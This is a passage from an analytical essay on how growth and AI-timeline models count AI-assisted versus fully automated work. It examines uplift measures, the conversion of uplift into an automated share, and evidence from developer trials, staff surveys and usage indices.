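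But this evidence that growth comes from automation, and not from machines helping people with their own tasks, depends on how well Deep Research distinguished the two when it counted partly automated tasks. In one of their robustness checks, Jones and Tonetti halve the automation rate, which would be right if half of what Deep Research recorded as automation was really machines helping people. The upper limit on the contribution from people and other sources then rises from −0.1% to 1.1% a year, and the machines' minimum lead shrinks from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1.

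### Automation as a matter of cost

In place of GATE's compute threshold, Jones and Tonetti have a cost rule, under which the cheaper of labor and capital does the whole task. A firm gives task i to machines when

$$\frac{\psi_{k,i}}{r} \ge \frac{\psi_{\ell,i}}{w}$$

where r is the price of a unit of capital and w is the wage.

If productivity and prices change smoothly, a firm switches a task from workers to machines just as the two costs become equal, so the switch itself saves nothing. The firm benefits afterward, because the task then gets cheaper as fast as machines improve.

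The cost rule also implies, though Jones and Tonetti don't discuss it, that if AI makes people more productive at a task, machines have to become cheaper before they can take it over. At $100 an hour, the programmer's feature costs $600 by hand but $200 with an assistant, ignoring the price of the assistant. An AI that could build it alone for $300, including the cost of any mistakes, would replace a programmer working by hand but not one with an assistant. Better assistants can therefore hold down the automated share while raising output, so the automated share alone would understate AI's contribution.

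### Slow growth and how fast people improve

Jones and Tonetti use their model to simulate the future. Output pays for research, research produces ideas, and ideas improve machines, which then take over more tasks and raise output further. The main calibrations differ in how quickly machines improve:

- If machines keep improving as they have in private business as a whole, growth reaches only about 2.5% a year by 2075. Average income in 2060 is 13% higher than it would have been at a constant growth rate.
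- If all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

Jones's slides from May have a somewhat faster version of the computer-industry case, in which growth reaches 13%.

Both calibrations assume that people get better at their own tasks by 0.5% a year, a number Jones and Tonetti chose by introspection. Assistance would change this number. In a version where people must always do 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls to exactly 0.5% a year, because by then the economy can improve only as fast as people do. If AI made people 3% better at those tasks every year, long-run growth would be 3% a year. A single jump in m from 1 to 3 would raise the level of output but not its long-run growth. To raise growth permanently, assistants would have to keep improving,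 and time spent checking may limit that improvement.

The assumption also affects whether growth explodes. Jones and Tonetti calculate a measure of how strongly growth leads to further growth, and growth explodes if the measure is above 1. It is 2.06 for the computer industry and 0.95 for private business. Raising the 0.5% to about 0.7% would raise the measure for private business above 1, if new ideas kept making people better at that rate. The explosion would still be very far in the future, but a result this close to the threshold shouldn't depend on a guess about how fast people improve.

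*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes much of the disagreement about AI and growth to how seriously each group takes weak links. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a response to one of Jones's talks, gives a different explanation. The post gives Jones's σ as 0.2 but argues that σ stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labor. It predicts that robots will match a typical person at general labor around the end of this decade and that growth will be at least 30% a year by 2040. It expects the remaining bottlenecks to be things like energy.

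This objection is partly compatible with Jones and Tonetti's model, since growth also explodes there once machines can do everything. The dispute is mainly about how soon that happens. Bayesian Investor relies on benchmarks in which AI completes longer and longer tasks, and makes a considerable leap by extending the trend to physical work. But if the prediction is right, people will spend only a few more years checking AI's work in the tasks that matter for growth, and m will have little effect on output after that. If some of those tasks take decades to automate, as Jones and Tonetti expect of rewiring an old building or running a kindergarten class, how well AI helps people do them could affect growth for just as long.

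## Models that convert measured speed-ups into an automated share

Davidson's model and GATE start with an automated share and calculate how much it raises output. Two newer models of AI research also use an automated share, but set its starting value from estimates of uplift. If engineers do 1.6 times as much work with AI as without it, these models solve for the automated share that would produce that increase. Some of that uplift comes from people prompting AI and checking its work, so the models count this assisted work as a smaller amount of full automation.

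### The AI Futures Model's automation curve

The AI Futures Model, released in December 2025, divides the coding work at a leading AI company into many tasks. The labor on task i is

$$G_i = H_i + \eta_i C_i$$

where H_i is the human labor on the task, C_i is the computing power that runs AI on it, and η_i is the AI labor that each unit of computing power supplies. As in GATE, AI contributes nothing to a task (η_i is zero) until effective compute reaches the level that the task requires. After that, η_i rises with effective compute. The parameter ρ is −2, which corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of one-third, so tasks replace one another less easily than in Davidson's model.

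The model's developers account for AI assistance when they fit the curve that gives the share of coding tasks automated at each level of effective compute. The formula itself doesn't make an hour of a programmer's time more productive. The developers have acknowledged that explicitly modeling how programmers delegate and review work would be more accurate, but they didn't finish doing this before the release.

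In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain that three choices determine this part of the model. Present coding uplift sets how much of the work AI can do today. The *Automated Coder* milestone sets the level of effective compute at which the automated share reaches 100%. The shape of the curve between those points depends on whether a few hard tasks remain unautomated long after AI can do the others.

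The curve is logistic, or S-shaped, and by default it would level off at 105%. The ceiling is above 100% so that the curve reaches full automation at a finite level of effective compute. If it leveled off at 100%, it would approach full automation but never reach it. Thomas Kwa, in the simpler model that METR published, calls the 105% "somewhat arbitrary".

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project defined an Automated Coder as an AI that could fully automate a project's coding and replace its whole coding staff. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes the same milestone as the point at which a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

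The layoff test is easier to pass than "fully automate" suggests, because it compares AI alone with people alone. Suppose a company's engineers would produce 100 units of software a month without AI, AI would produce 100 without the engineers, and the two together produce 300. The company has reached the milestone, since losing the engineers would be no worse than losing the AI. But laying them off would still cost it two-thirds of its output. (The December model already used this comparison in its calculations, and allowed the AI 5% of the company's computing power.)

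The two wordings are nearly equivalent in the model. With ρ at −2, every task is essential, so an AI that could do 99% of coding tasks would produce nothing if nobody did the rest. An AI working alone therefore can't match the human staff until it can do every task.

### Kwa's simpler model

Kwa's model has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model, and doesn't separate coding from other research skills. It consists of two equations:

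$$S' = \left(\frac{L}{1-f}\right)^{\alpha} C^{\zeta}\, S^{1-\beta}, \qquad f = \frac{1}{1 + \left(E_{1/2}/CS\right)^{v}}$$

S is software efficiency and S′ is the rate at which it increases. L is human labor, C is computing power and CS is effective compute. E_½ is the effective compute at which AI can do half of research tasks. A larger β means better software is harder to improve further.

In the first equation, all the people work on the tasks that have not been automated. The equation omits AI labor because automated tasks never delay the others. The exponent α is between about 0.1 and 0.35, so doubling the research staff speeds up software progress by only 7% to 27%.

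The parameter v sets how quickly AI takes over tasks as it improves. Across Kwa's range for v, effective compute must grow by a factor of 4.5 to 67 to raise the automated share, f, from 50% to 73%. Unlike the AI Futures Model's curve, Kwa's never reaches 100%.

Kwa describes his parameter values as basically educated guesses, drawn from other models and from asking around. They include a range of 0.25 to 0.5 for f in January 2026, which corresponds to an uplift of 1.33 to 2.

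The two equations imply a simple rule for how uplift grows, although Kwa's note doesn't derive it. Writing U for uplift and substituting the formula for f into U = 1/(1−f) gives

$$U - 1 = \left(\frac{CS}{E_{1/2}}\right)^{v}$$

So if effective compute grows exponentially, U − 1 does too. The simplest forecast in the AI Futures Project's August update also assumes that U − 1 doubles at regular intervals. Kwa's initial growth rates (fivefold a year for software and 2.6-fold for computing power) imply that U − 1 doubles every 5 to 14 months, depending on v. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the update's three authors, uses 5 months.

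### What an uplift of 1.6 becomes

Suppose a laboratory measures an uplift of 1.6. Kwa's rule, run backward, gives

$$f = 1 - \frac{1}{U} = 1 - \frac{1}{1.6} = 0.375$$

The model then treats 37.5% of research tasks as automated. But very different laboratories could report the same uplift:

- At laboratory A, AI does 37.5% of the work with no human labor and doesn't help with the rest.
- At laboratory B, AI helps with half of the work, with an assistance multiplier of 4, and people do the other half by hand.
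- At laboratory C, AI helps with everything, each task takes people 1/1.6 of the time it used to, and a person checks every result.

In all three laboratories, AI saves 37.5% of the human time that a given amount of research takes. The conversion therefore gives the exact share of time saved at all three, but the correct share of work automated only at laboratory A. If everyone went home for a week, AI at laboratory A could keep working on its tasks, while AI at B and C would have nobody to prompt it or check the results. Laboratory A could also buy more computing power and run more AI on its automated tasks, whereas extra AI output at laboratory C would have to wait for someone to read it.

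The conversion also depends on how the model combines tasks. Kwa's rule allows no substitution between them. If tasks can partly replace one another and AI labor is abundant, a smaller automated share is enough to produce the same uplift:

| Measured uplift | Kwa's rule | ρ = −2, unlimited AI labor | ρ = −0.5, unlimited AI labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 38% | 27% | 15% |
| 2 | 50% | 37% | 21% |
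| 4 | 75% | 60% | 37% |
| 10 | 90% | 78% | 54% |

The last two columns use the substitution parameters of the AI Futures Model and Davidson's model. The AI Futures Model limits AI labor, so its own conversion would differ from the one in the table. Still, a forecaster can't use one model's automated share in another without recalculating it from the uplift.

A reader of the August update raised the more basic objection that even a large speed-up for programmers doesn't show that AI can work without them. If AI makes each programmer 20 times as productive but produces nothing alone, a company that lays off all its programmers will get nothing from it. The reader suggested giving much more weight to evidence of AI working independently than to evidence of speed-ups.

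The AI Futures Model avoids this problem only by assuming that the curve crosses 100%. The AI Futures Project considers it unrealistic that some important coding tasks would always need people. That may well be right, but a measured uplift doesn't establish it. In the August update, Kokotajlo gives an uplift of 20 at the Automated Coder milestone, a little below the full model's 32. Under Kwa's rule, an uplift of 20 means that AI has automated 95% of tasks and people still do the other 5%. A company with that uplift could therefore either no longer need its programmers or be unable to ship anything without them.

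### More engineers, faster engineers and faster research

"Twice as productive" can also mean several different things. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* separates them by asking what a company would accept in exchange for its AI:

- *Serial labor acceleration* is X if the company would be equally happy with no AI but with employees who did everything X times as fast, including thinking and meetings.
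- *Parallel labor acceleration* is X if it would be equally happy with no AI but X times as many employees of similar skill.
- *Current work acceleration* is X if last week's work would have taken X times as long without AI.

A serial acceleration of 2 is worth much more than a parallel acceleration of 2, because ten people can't finish a project in a tenth of the time it takes one. Current work acceleration tends to be the highest figure, because people use AI for things they would never have done by hand. For example, Kwa's colleagues at METR have used AI to diagram all the dependencies between tasks in a project.

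Kwa's formula spreads more people over each remaining task, so it needs a parallel figure. The distinction can change f a great deal. Redwood Research's formula for algorithmic progress is

$$\text{speed of algorithmic progress} = (\text{serial labor})^{0.55} \times (\text{experiment compute})^{0.45}$$

In this formula, researchers who work 1.6 times as fast speed up progress by about 30%. In Kwa's model, with α at 0.2, the company would need about 3.6 times as many researchers for the same effect. So if an uplift of 1.6 is serial, its parallel equivalent is about 3.6, and f is 72%, not 38%. The 72% is only an illustration, because this calculation mixes two models with rough exponents. But a survey that doesn't specify whether the acceleration is serial or parallel can't be used to estimate f even approximately.

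An uplift in coding also shrinks as it passes through to AI progress as a whole. Researchers do other things besides coding, they need computing power to test their ideas, and part of AI progress comes from larger training runs. Redwood Research attributes about two-thirds of progress to algorithms and one-third to the growth of training compute. Suppose AI makes coding four times as fast, coding took half of a researcher's time, and code and other work combine with an elasticity of 1, as in Kwa's central case:

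| What speeds up | Uplift | f if a modeler converts it with Kwa's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 4 | 75% |
| A researcher's total output | 2 | 50% |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.46 | 32% |
| AI progress overall | 1.31 | 24% |

The AI Futures Model takes the speed-up in coding as its input and uses separate equations for the later steps. Kwa's model takes the speed-up in research labor. Using the overall speed-up in either model would count the limits on computing power twice, once in the speed-up and again in the model.

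### Estimates for the AI laboratories

In August 2026, Kokotajlo estimated present coding uplift at 2x. He took a METR trial as suggesting a lower bound of about 1.04x. He also considered an April survey in which Anthropic staff reported an average of 4x, and Ryan Greenblatt's private estimate of 1.7x for all research labor.

The growth rate came from comparing Anthropic's surveys. Reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so U − 1 grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. The AI Futures Project lengthened this to 3.5 months because the newer model was above the long-term capabilities trend, and Kokotajlo settled on 5 months, partly out of deference to other researchers. He argues that staff probably exaggerate their uplift, but that this hardly affects the doubling time unless the exaggeration is growing.

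That is less reassuring than it sounds, because U − 1 started so small. If the true uplift had been 1.5 at the start, U − 1 would have grown sixfold instead of twelvefold. The two figures also aren't quite alike, because the 1.25 is a median for a group chosen from the 30 heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool, while the 4 is a geometric mean.

There are other reasons to doubt surveys. METR's review of Anthropic's February risk report (2026) found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its sample size and framing, and because people answer such questions poorly. Answers also depend on whether the question is about speed or value. In a separate METR survey (2026), participants reported that AI made them a median of 3 times as fast but increased the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2.

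When the April survey came out, Redwood Research considered a serial acceleration of 4 at Anthropic very unlikely and guessed about 1.55. Anthropic said that AI had sped up its overall progress by well under a factor of 2. This is consistent with the survey, because by Redwood Research's formula even a serial acceleration of 4 would speed up overall progress by a factor of only 1.75.

Kwa estimated researcher uplift from code output instead of self-reports. From the eightfold rise in code at Anthropic, he got a figure of 2.8. This falls to between 2.3 and 2.7 if AI speeds up low-stakes code more than high-stakes code, and to between about 1.8 and 2.1 if AI-assisted code is also 1.83 times as long for the same function. He calls the 1.83 figure sketchy. His overall estimate of uplift is 2.5, though he notes that others at METR disagree with him.

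The most thorough recent evidence measures Anthropic's progress as a whole. Between August and October 2026, METR staff spent 11 weeks studying the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), other ways of analyzing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other laboratories' models lowers the estimate to 1.4.

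METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't check this figure properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that the evidence METR saw often had several plausible interpretations.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer from METR's figures that AI is speeding up Anthropic's overall progress by a factor of 1.7. (Adding 80% of a 0.9 increase to the old pace gives about the same number.) They stress that a 1.7-fold speed-up in overall progress is much larger than a 1.7-fold speed-up in labor. Even their most aggressive August forecast had given less than a 4% chance to a factor that high by November. They also extrapolate staff reports of labor uplift and Anthropic's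 graph of the percentage of its research tasks at various levels of automation.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much AI must increase research labor to double overall AI progress. Algorithms would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast, since training compute contributes the rest. If labor and experiment compute matter about equally, the required labor uplift is the square of that algorithmic speed-up, or 4 to 9. Ideas also get harder to find, and faster progress uses up the easy ones sooner, so after several months the required uplift might be around 10. Anthropic staff informally report about 12. Cotra uses an uplift of 10 to mean that each researcher gets ten days of work done in one, not that each has become a team of ten.

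Under Kwa's rule, an uplift of 10 would make f equal to 90%. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reports a much lower figure of 26% from the company in September. The two percentages aren't strictly comparable, since work that Claude leads may still involve people. If AI did 26% of the work with no human time, that alone would give an uplift of 1.35. To reach 10, people would have to do the remaining 74% about 7.4 times as fast. If the uplift of 10 and the 26% share are both roughly right, most of the uplift comes from assisted work, and an automated share of 90% would greatly overstate how much of the laboratory's work is automated.

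The uplift of 10 may be too high. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers became more productive would buy more computing power for their experiments. Counting that extra compute lowers AI's share of the acceleration from 80% to less than 50%. METR is confident that faster growth in *training* compute doesn't explain the acceleration, but experiment compute is separate. With Redwood Research's exponents, speeding up algorithmic progress 2.5-fold takes a labor uplift of 5.3 if experiment compute stays on its previous trend, but only 2.5 if it rises in proportion to labor. Kwa's rule would give an f of 81% in the first case and 60% in the second.

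### Whether uplift is the best thing to measure

Before August, the AI Futures Project forecast the Automated Coder milestone using METR's *time horizon*, the length of task an AI can complete, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Nobody knows what time horizon an AI would need to replace a coding staff, or whether any finite value would be enough. The AI Futures Project now gives uplift the most weight because it considers the uplift at the milestone much less uncertain than the time horizon and expects uplift to follow a steadier trend. Uplift also accounts for the time people spend prompting and checking, which a test of AI working alone leaves out.

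The same update concedes that time horizon is easier to measure than uplift. Researchers can give every new model the same tasks, but measuring uplift requires an estimate of what people would have done without AI, and fewer and fewer people at these companies work without it. Kwa suggests using transcripts of people working with AI, among other methods. When METR (2026) used transcripts from seven of its own technical staff, the estimated time savings on AI-assisted tasks ranged from 1.5-fold to 13-fold. Under Kwa's rule, f would be between 33% and 92%.

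Measuring the automated share directly is no easier, because it requires deciding how to count a task that AI does under supervision. Hours of AI work are easy to record but hard to interpret. *Is the 3x AI Productivity Gain just a Computer that Never Sleeps?* (Tunguz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's research staff logged 3.14 agent-workdays for every 8-hour human workday in August. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found six hours of interactive agent work for every hour that employees worked. If f were agents' share of all hours at Anthropic, it would be 86%, which implies an uplift of 7. That calculation holds only if an hour of an agent's work is worth an hour of a person's. Wilmers and colleagues also found that even non-technical employees would need half their work week to read everything their agents produce.

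## Measured gains from assistance

A single uplift figure for a laboratory leaves out most of what a model with assisted tasks would need. The model would have to know what share of tasks people do with AI, and the assistance multiplier m on those tasks. To predict how m changes as AI improves, it would also need the quantities behind m. In the simplest of the checking models, where a task takes h minutes by hand and each attempt with AI costs t minutes of human time and succeeds with probability q,

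$$m = \frac{hq}{t}$$

Researchers have estimated m several times and q on thousands of tasks. There is much less evidence on t, and the share of tasks depends heavily on what counts as a task.

### Trials with software developers

METR ran a randomized trial from February to June 2025 with 16 experienced developers, who listed 246 tasks from their own open-source projects. Most tasks were small enough to finish in an hour or two. For each task, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI. Tasks with AI allowed took 19% longer, which makes m about 0.84. According to the Complex Systems podcast episode *The great developer speed-up, with Joel Becker of METR*, predictions before the trial were that AI would make the work 24% to 40% faster. Afterward, the developers still believed that AI had made them 20% faster.

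The trial randomly assigned which tasks got AI, so this result doesn't depend on anyone's guess about how long the work would have taken otherwise. It can be used to set m for experts working on code they know well with early-2025 tools. It provides little evidence about unfamiliar code, and the tools have changed a lot since. One participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that a slowdown was plausible at the time of the trial, but much harder to believe a few months later.

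METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, covering more than 800 tasks. The table converts the results in METR (2026) into multipliers, with ranges from the confidence intervals.

| Group | Change in time with AI allowed | m | Range of m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, original developers | +19% | 0.84 | 0.72–0.98 |
| Late 2025, returning developers | −18% | 1.22 | 0.92–1.61 |
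| Late 2025, new developers | −4% | 1.04 | 0.92–1.18 |

Both of the later ranges include 1, so on these numbers alone AI may have saved no time. (Kokotajlo presumably took his lower bound for coding uplift from the 1.04.) But METR considers the later estimates unreliable and probably too low, because the developers and tasks that AI would speed up most were the most likely to be missing. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some developers too. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI.

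One developer described avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. A single task like that can save more time than all the others combined. Suppose a developer has ten 2-hour tasks on which m is 1.04, and one 20-hour task that AI cuts to 2 hours. If the developer submits only the ten small tasks to the trial, the measured m is 1.04. Across all eleven, 40 hours of work takes about 21, so m is 1.9.

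The participant quoted above had also withheld important or daunting tasks from the first trial, so selection may partly explain the 2025 slowdown too. However, METR says the problem has grown since then.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside analysis, looked for larger gains among the tasks that developers did submit. It estimated a 6% speed-up overall, 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, and 25% for the developer who gained most. So developers had some idea of where AI would help, which makes it more likely that the withheld tasks would have raised the average, though the size of the increase can't be estimated from this analysis.

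Agents also made human time harder to record. Some developers worked on something else while an agent ran, and then didn't know how many hours to report for either task.

The newest trial avoids several of these problems by giving everyone the same task and counting only active human time. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a November pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster. METR randomly assigned them to one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the more capable Fable 5. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with Opus 4.6, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

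That figure is the ratio of two multipliers. If m was 1.5 with Opus 4.6, it was about 2.7 with Fable 5, and if it was 3 with Opus 4.6, it was about 5.4 with Fable 5. Nobody has to work without AI, which solves the recruitment problem but also means the design can't measure m itself. It could be very useful for tracking how m grows from one model to the next. The task also favors AI, because a person can run a script to see whether it has become faster. Work that someone has to read and judge might gain less from a better model.

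### Help with a step or with the whole task

Screen recordings show how people use AI, which trials that allow or forbid it do not. Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, recorded the screens of 48 freelancers, three on each of 16 tasks such as analyzing stock data or designing a logo, and let them use any tools they liked. Those who used AI for a single step were 24.3% faster than those who worked without it, while those who relied on it for the whole task were 17.7% slower. These results correspond to an m of roughly 1.2 to 1.3 for help with a step and 0.85 for handing over the task.

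The samples behind these two figures are tiny. About a quarter of the workflows involved AI, and three-quarters of those used it for single steps, which leaves roughly nine workflows in one group and three in the other. The freelancers also chose how to use AI. Wang and colleagues suggest that people with less expertise were more likely to hand over everything, and this alone could make a gain look like a loss. Suppose most workers need 3 hours without AI, but a less experienced one needs 5. If AI cuts that person's time to 3.5 hours, the comparison shows a 17% slowdown, although AI saved 30% of the time.

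The direction of the result is still plausible. When Wang and colleagues ran AI agents alone on the same tasks, their success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower than people's. According to the formula for chains of steps, checking each step also works better than checking only the end when success rates are low. Agents have improved greatly since 2025, so the slowdown is weak evidence about the effect of handing over whole tasks today.

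The recordings may be more useful for what they show about splitting tasks into steps. Among people who worked without AI, 84% of the steps in one person's workflow matched another's. When people used AI for one step, their workflows still matched these unassisted ones by 76.8%. When they used it for the whole task, the match fell to 40.3%, as they did less writing and building and more reviewing and debugging. A modeler could therefore represent AI help with a single step fairly well by splitting the task into the steps people follow without AI, but most of those steps no longer match when AI is used for the whole task.

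### How often AI succeeds

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence on q. The researchers selected more than 6,000 O\*NET tasks on which a language model could plausibly cut the time needed by at least 10%. They wrote realistic examples of each task and had 41 models answer them. People with experience of the job scored the answers from 1 to 9, where 7 or more meant that a manager would accept the work without edits.

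Across all the models, 60% of answers met that standard, 49.7% were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% were better. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the leading models' success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, most of these tasks will have success rates of 88% to 97% by 2030. Mertens and colleagues describe this projection as an upper bound because growth in computing power may slow.

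Even this fast improvement increases m only modestly when entered into the formula. In the earlier example of a 10-minute step with a 3-minute check, m is 2 at q = 0.6, 2.3 at q = 0.7, and between 2.9 and 3.2 at the success rates projected for 2030.

Mertens and colleagues also found that making a task ten times as long lowers AI's success rate by only about 6.6 percentage points, starting from 60%. If the longer task were ten short ones in a row, each with an independent 60% chance of success, AI would get all ten right less than 1% of the time. So the chain formula, which assumes independent failures, could be far too pessimistic for this kind of work. But success falls about four times as steeply on METR's software and research tasks, which are closer to the work that matters inside an AI laboratory.

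These success rates were also measured under fairly simple conditions. Each prompt contained all the information the AI needed, and answers were limited to about 700 words. The AI didn't have to find files, ask a colleague what the customer wanted, or work in a half-finished spreadsheet. A person who uses AI for the same task at work has to supply the information, and t should include the time this takes.

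Mertens and colleagues classify answers that scored from 4 to 6 as useful with edits, which is assistance in the sense used here, but these answers count as failures in q. m is therefore calculated as if the worker threw such a draft away and started again, when in practice it may need five minutes of correction. A good model of assisted tasks would have a third outcome between success and failure, with its own editing time, which the study doesn't measure.

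Results on messier work are less encouraging. Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees. The tasks were demanding research work from a single employer. The result is fairly good evidence against counting those tasks as automated, but it is not evidence about m, because a draft that falls short of an employee's work can still save the employee hours.

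AI may also succeed less often on the tasks where it saves the most time per attempt. A summary of the fourth report in the *Anthropic Economic Index* series, which tracks how people use Claude, describes larger speed-ups but lower success rates on complex tasks. The lower success rates partly offset the speed-ups. If an attempt takes a tenth as long as doing the task by hand but succeeds only half the time, m is 5.

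### Time spent checking

Since m = hq/t, a forecaster who knows m and q can work out t as a share of h. If q is 0.7, the m of 1.22 from METR's returning developers means that each attempt takes 57% of the time the task takes by hand. With an m of 3, the median speed-up that technical workers reported to METR in early 2026, each attempt takes 23%. For a two-hour task, each attempt would take 69 minutes of prompting and checking in the first case and 28 minutes in the second.

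The range is only illustrative, because the success rate comes from short written answers and the multipliers come from technical work. But it shows how little the available data constrain t. A forecaster could justify either figure, and once AI makes almost no mistakes, the limit on m would be 1.7 with the first and 4.3 with the second.

Transcripts of people working with AI don't capture some of the time they spend checking its work. In its study of staff who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, METR measured human time by adding up ten-minute windows in which the person typed at least one message. Someone who reads the AI's code for forty minutes without typing anything adds nothing to the total. The method can also overcount, since a person who types one message and then stops working is counted for the full ten minutes. An AI judge estimated how long the same work would have taken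 by hand, and its estimate was higher than the human one in most of the 34 cases that had both. METR therefore treats its estimates of the time saved as soft upper bounds.

### The share of work that people do with AI

Anthropic's Economic Index matches conversations with Claude to O\*NET tasks and sorts them into automation, where a person hands the task over, and augmentation, where the person works through it with Claude. Both categories are measured as shares of conversations, so the automation share can't be used as f, or the augmentation share as the fraction of tasks that are assisted. The data exclude work that people do without Claude, and a person may spend an hour checking the output of an "automated" conversation outside it.

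Anthropic acknowledges that its index also doesn't account for the size of tasks, so it doesn't distinguish a report that takes five minutes from one that takes five days. In its example, a developer uses Claude in one day for nine small documentation updates and one code change to critical infrastructure. The nine updates would dominate the statistics because each change counts equally.

Two Anthropic researchers, Tamkin and McCrory, came closer to what a growth model needs. They weighted O\*NET tasks by wages and found that people regularly use Claude for tasks worth around 11% of the total. From transcripts, they estimated that Claude cuts the time for a task by 80%, which makes m equal to 5. With an elasticity of substitution of 1, the gain in output is then about

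$$0.11 \times \ln 5 \approx 0.18$$

Anthropic spreads this over ten years, raising US labor productivity by 1.8% a year, and notes that the calculation assumes no further improvement in AI. It also warns that tasks where AI helps less could become bottlenecks. If tasks can't substitute for one another at all, the same 11% and m raise output by only 10%.

METR (2026) argues in a note on measuring uplift that the weak point is the step from conversations to tasks. An O\*NET task such as translating written material covers many kinds of work. Claude may translate a paragraph five times as fast as a person without speeding up everything a translator does under that heading. If the fivefold speed-up applied to only a quarter of the work within each task, the gain would be about 4%, not 18%. An index of conversations can't distinguish between these cases, because it contains only the work that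 people chose to bring to Claude.

### From chosen tasks to a whole workforce

The same problem arises for a single person. METR gives the example of a researcher who spends four hours of the day coding with Claude Code, which makes the coding four times as fast (m = 4), and four hours in meetings, where AI doesn't help. Without AI, the coding would have taken 16 hours and the meetings 4, so the researcher did 20 hours of work in 8, an uplift of 2.5.

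But without AI the researcher would never have planned 16 hours of coding. METR distinguishes three measures of uplift:

- Uplift on *new tasks* is the time saved on the work people do now that they have AI.
- Uplift on *old tasks* is the time saved on the work they did before.
- Uplift in *value* is the increase in how much their work is worth, allowing for changes in what they do.

If people divide their time well, the uplift in value lies between the other two. Suppose the researcher also spent half of each day coding before AI, and the value of a day is the square root of the product of coding output and meeting output, the formula METR's note uses for its own examples. The work of an old 8-hour day now takes 5 hours, 4 of meetings and 1 of coding, so the uplift on old tasks is 1.6. Coding output per day has quadrupled and meeting output hasn't changed, so the uplift in value is the square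 root of 4, or 2.

| Measure | Uplift | f under Kwa's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Old tasks | 1.6 | 38% |
| Value | 2 | 50% |
| New tasks | 2.5 | 60% |

The AI is the same in every row. A model that already shifts workers toward the tasks where AI helps should start from m on each task and the time people spent on that task before AI. Using the uplift on new tasks instead would count that shift twice.

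The gap between the measures widens as AI gets better. In METR's more extreme example, AI speeds up a task fivefold, and the uplift is 1.67 on old tasks, 2.24 in value and 3 on new tasks. Much of the gap comes from what METR calls "Cadillac tasks", which people do only because AI has made them quick. These tasks made up about 47% of the estimated hours in a small sample of one METR staff member's finished code changes.

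The ordering of the three measures depends on people knowing where AI helps them, and the developers in the 2025 trial didn't. Surveys, too, can measure only what people believe. In METR's survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent put the uplift in value at 1.3 for March 2025, 2 for March 2026 and 2.5 for March 2027. The first figure is for a period when AI was slowing down the open-source developers in METR's trial, though they and the survey respondents were mostly different people. METR looked closely at seven respondents who had reported at least a tenfold increase on two or more questions. It could see public output from two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

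The survey's forecast is cautious by the standards of the AI Futures Project. If uplift minus 1 kept growing as fast as it did between the first two answers, uplift would reach 4.3 in March 2027. Respondents may be less willing than forecasters to extrapolate, or they may see bottlenecks in their own work.

Whole days of work are a better basis than selected tasks for estimating gains across a workforce. Epoch AI estimated how many hours of an engineer's effort each day's contributions to the code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, represented. Among 41 contributors, the share of working days with at least 12 hours' worth of output rose from 7.1% in the third quarter of 2025 to 25.1% in the second quarter of 2026. The share with at least 24 hours' worth rose from 0.7% to 8.2%.

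If someone works eight hours and produces 24 hours' worth of output, the uplift is 3. Such days were still rare in mid-2026, even among people building an AI coding tool. On three days in four, the output was below 12 hours' worth, an uplift of less than 1.5. The contributors presumably also did work that never reached this repository, so their real output was higher. Epoch doesn't know how long the same people would have taken without AI, and describes the results as suggestive of uplift but not causal evidence.

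Company-wide measures, such as METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration, reflect m even less directly. A forecaster can use them to test a finished model but can't determine m from them alone, because many combinations of m, checking time and automated share would produce the same acceleration.

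## How the counting rule moves forecast dates

Assisted work can move the forecast date of full automation in four ways. It speeds up research before AI can do everything, and it attracts investment sooner. It can also make current AI look further along, which changes the estimate of how much progress remains. Finally, it can meet the milestone itself if work that a person checks counts.

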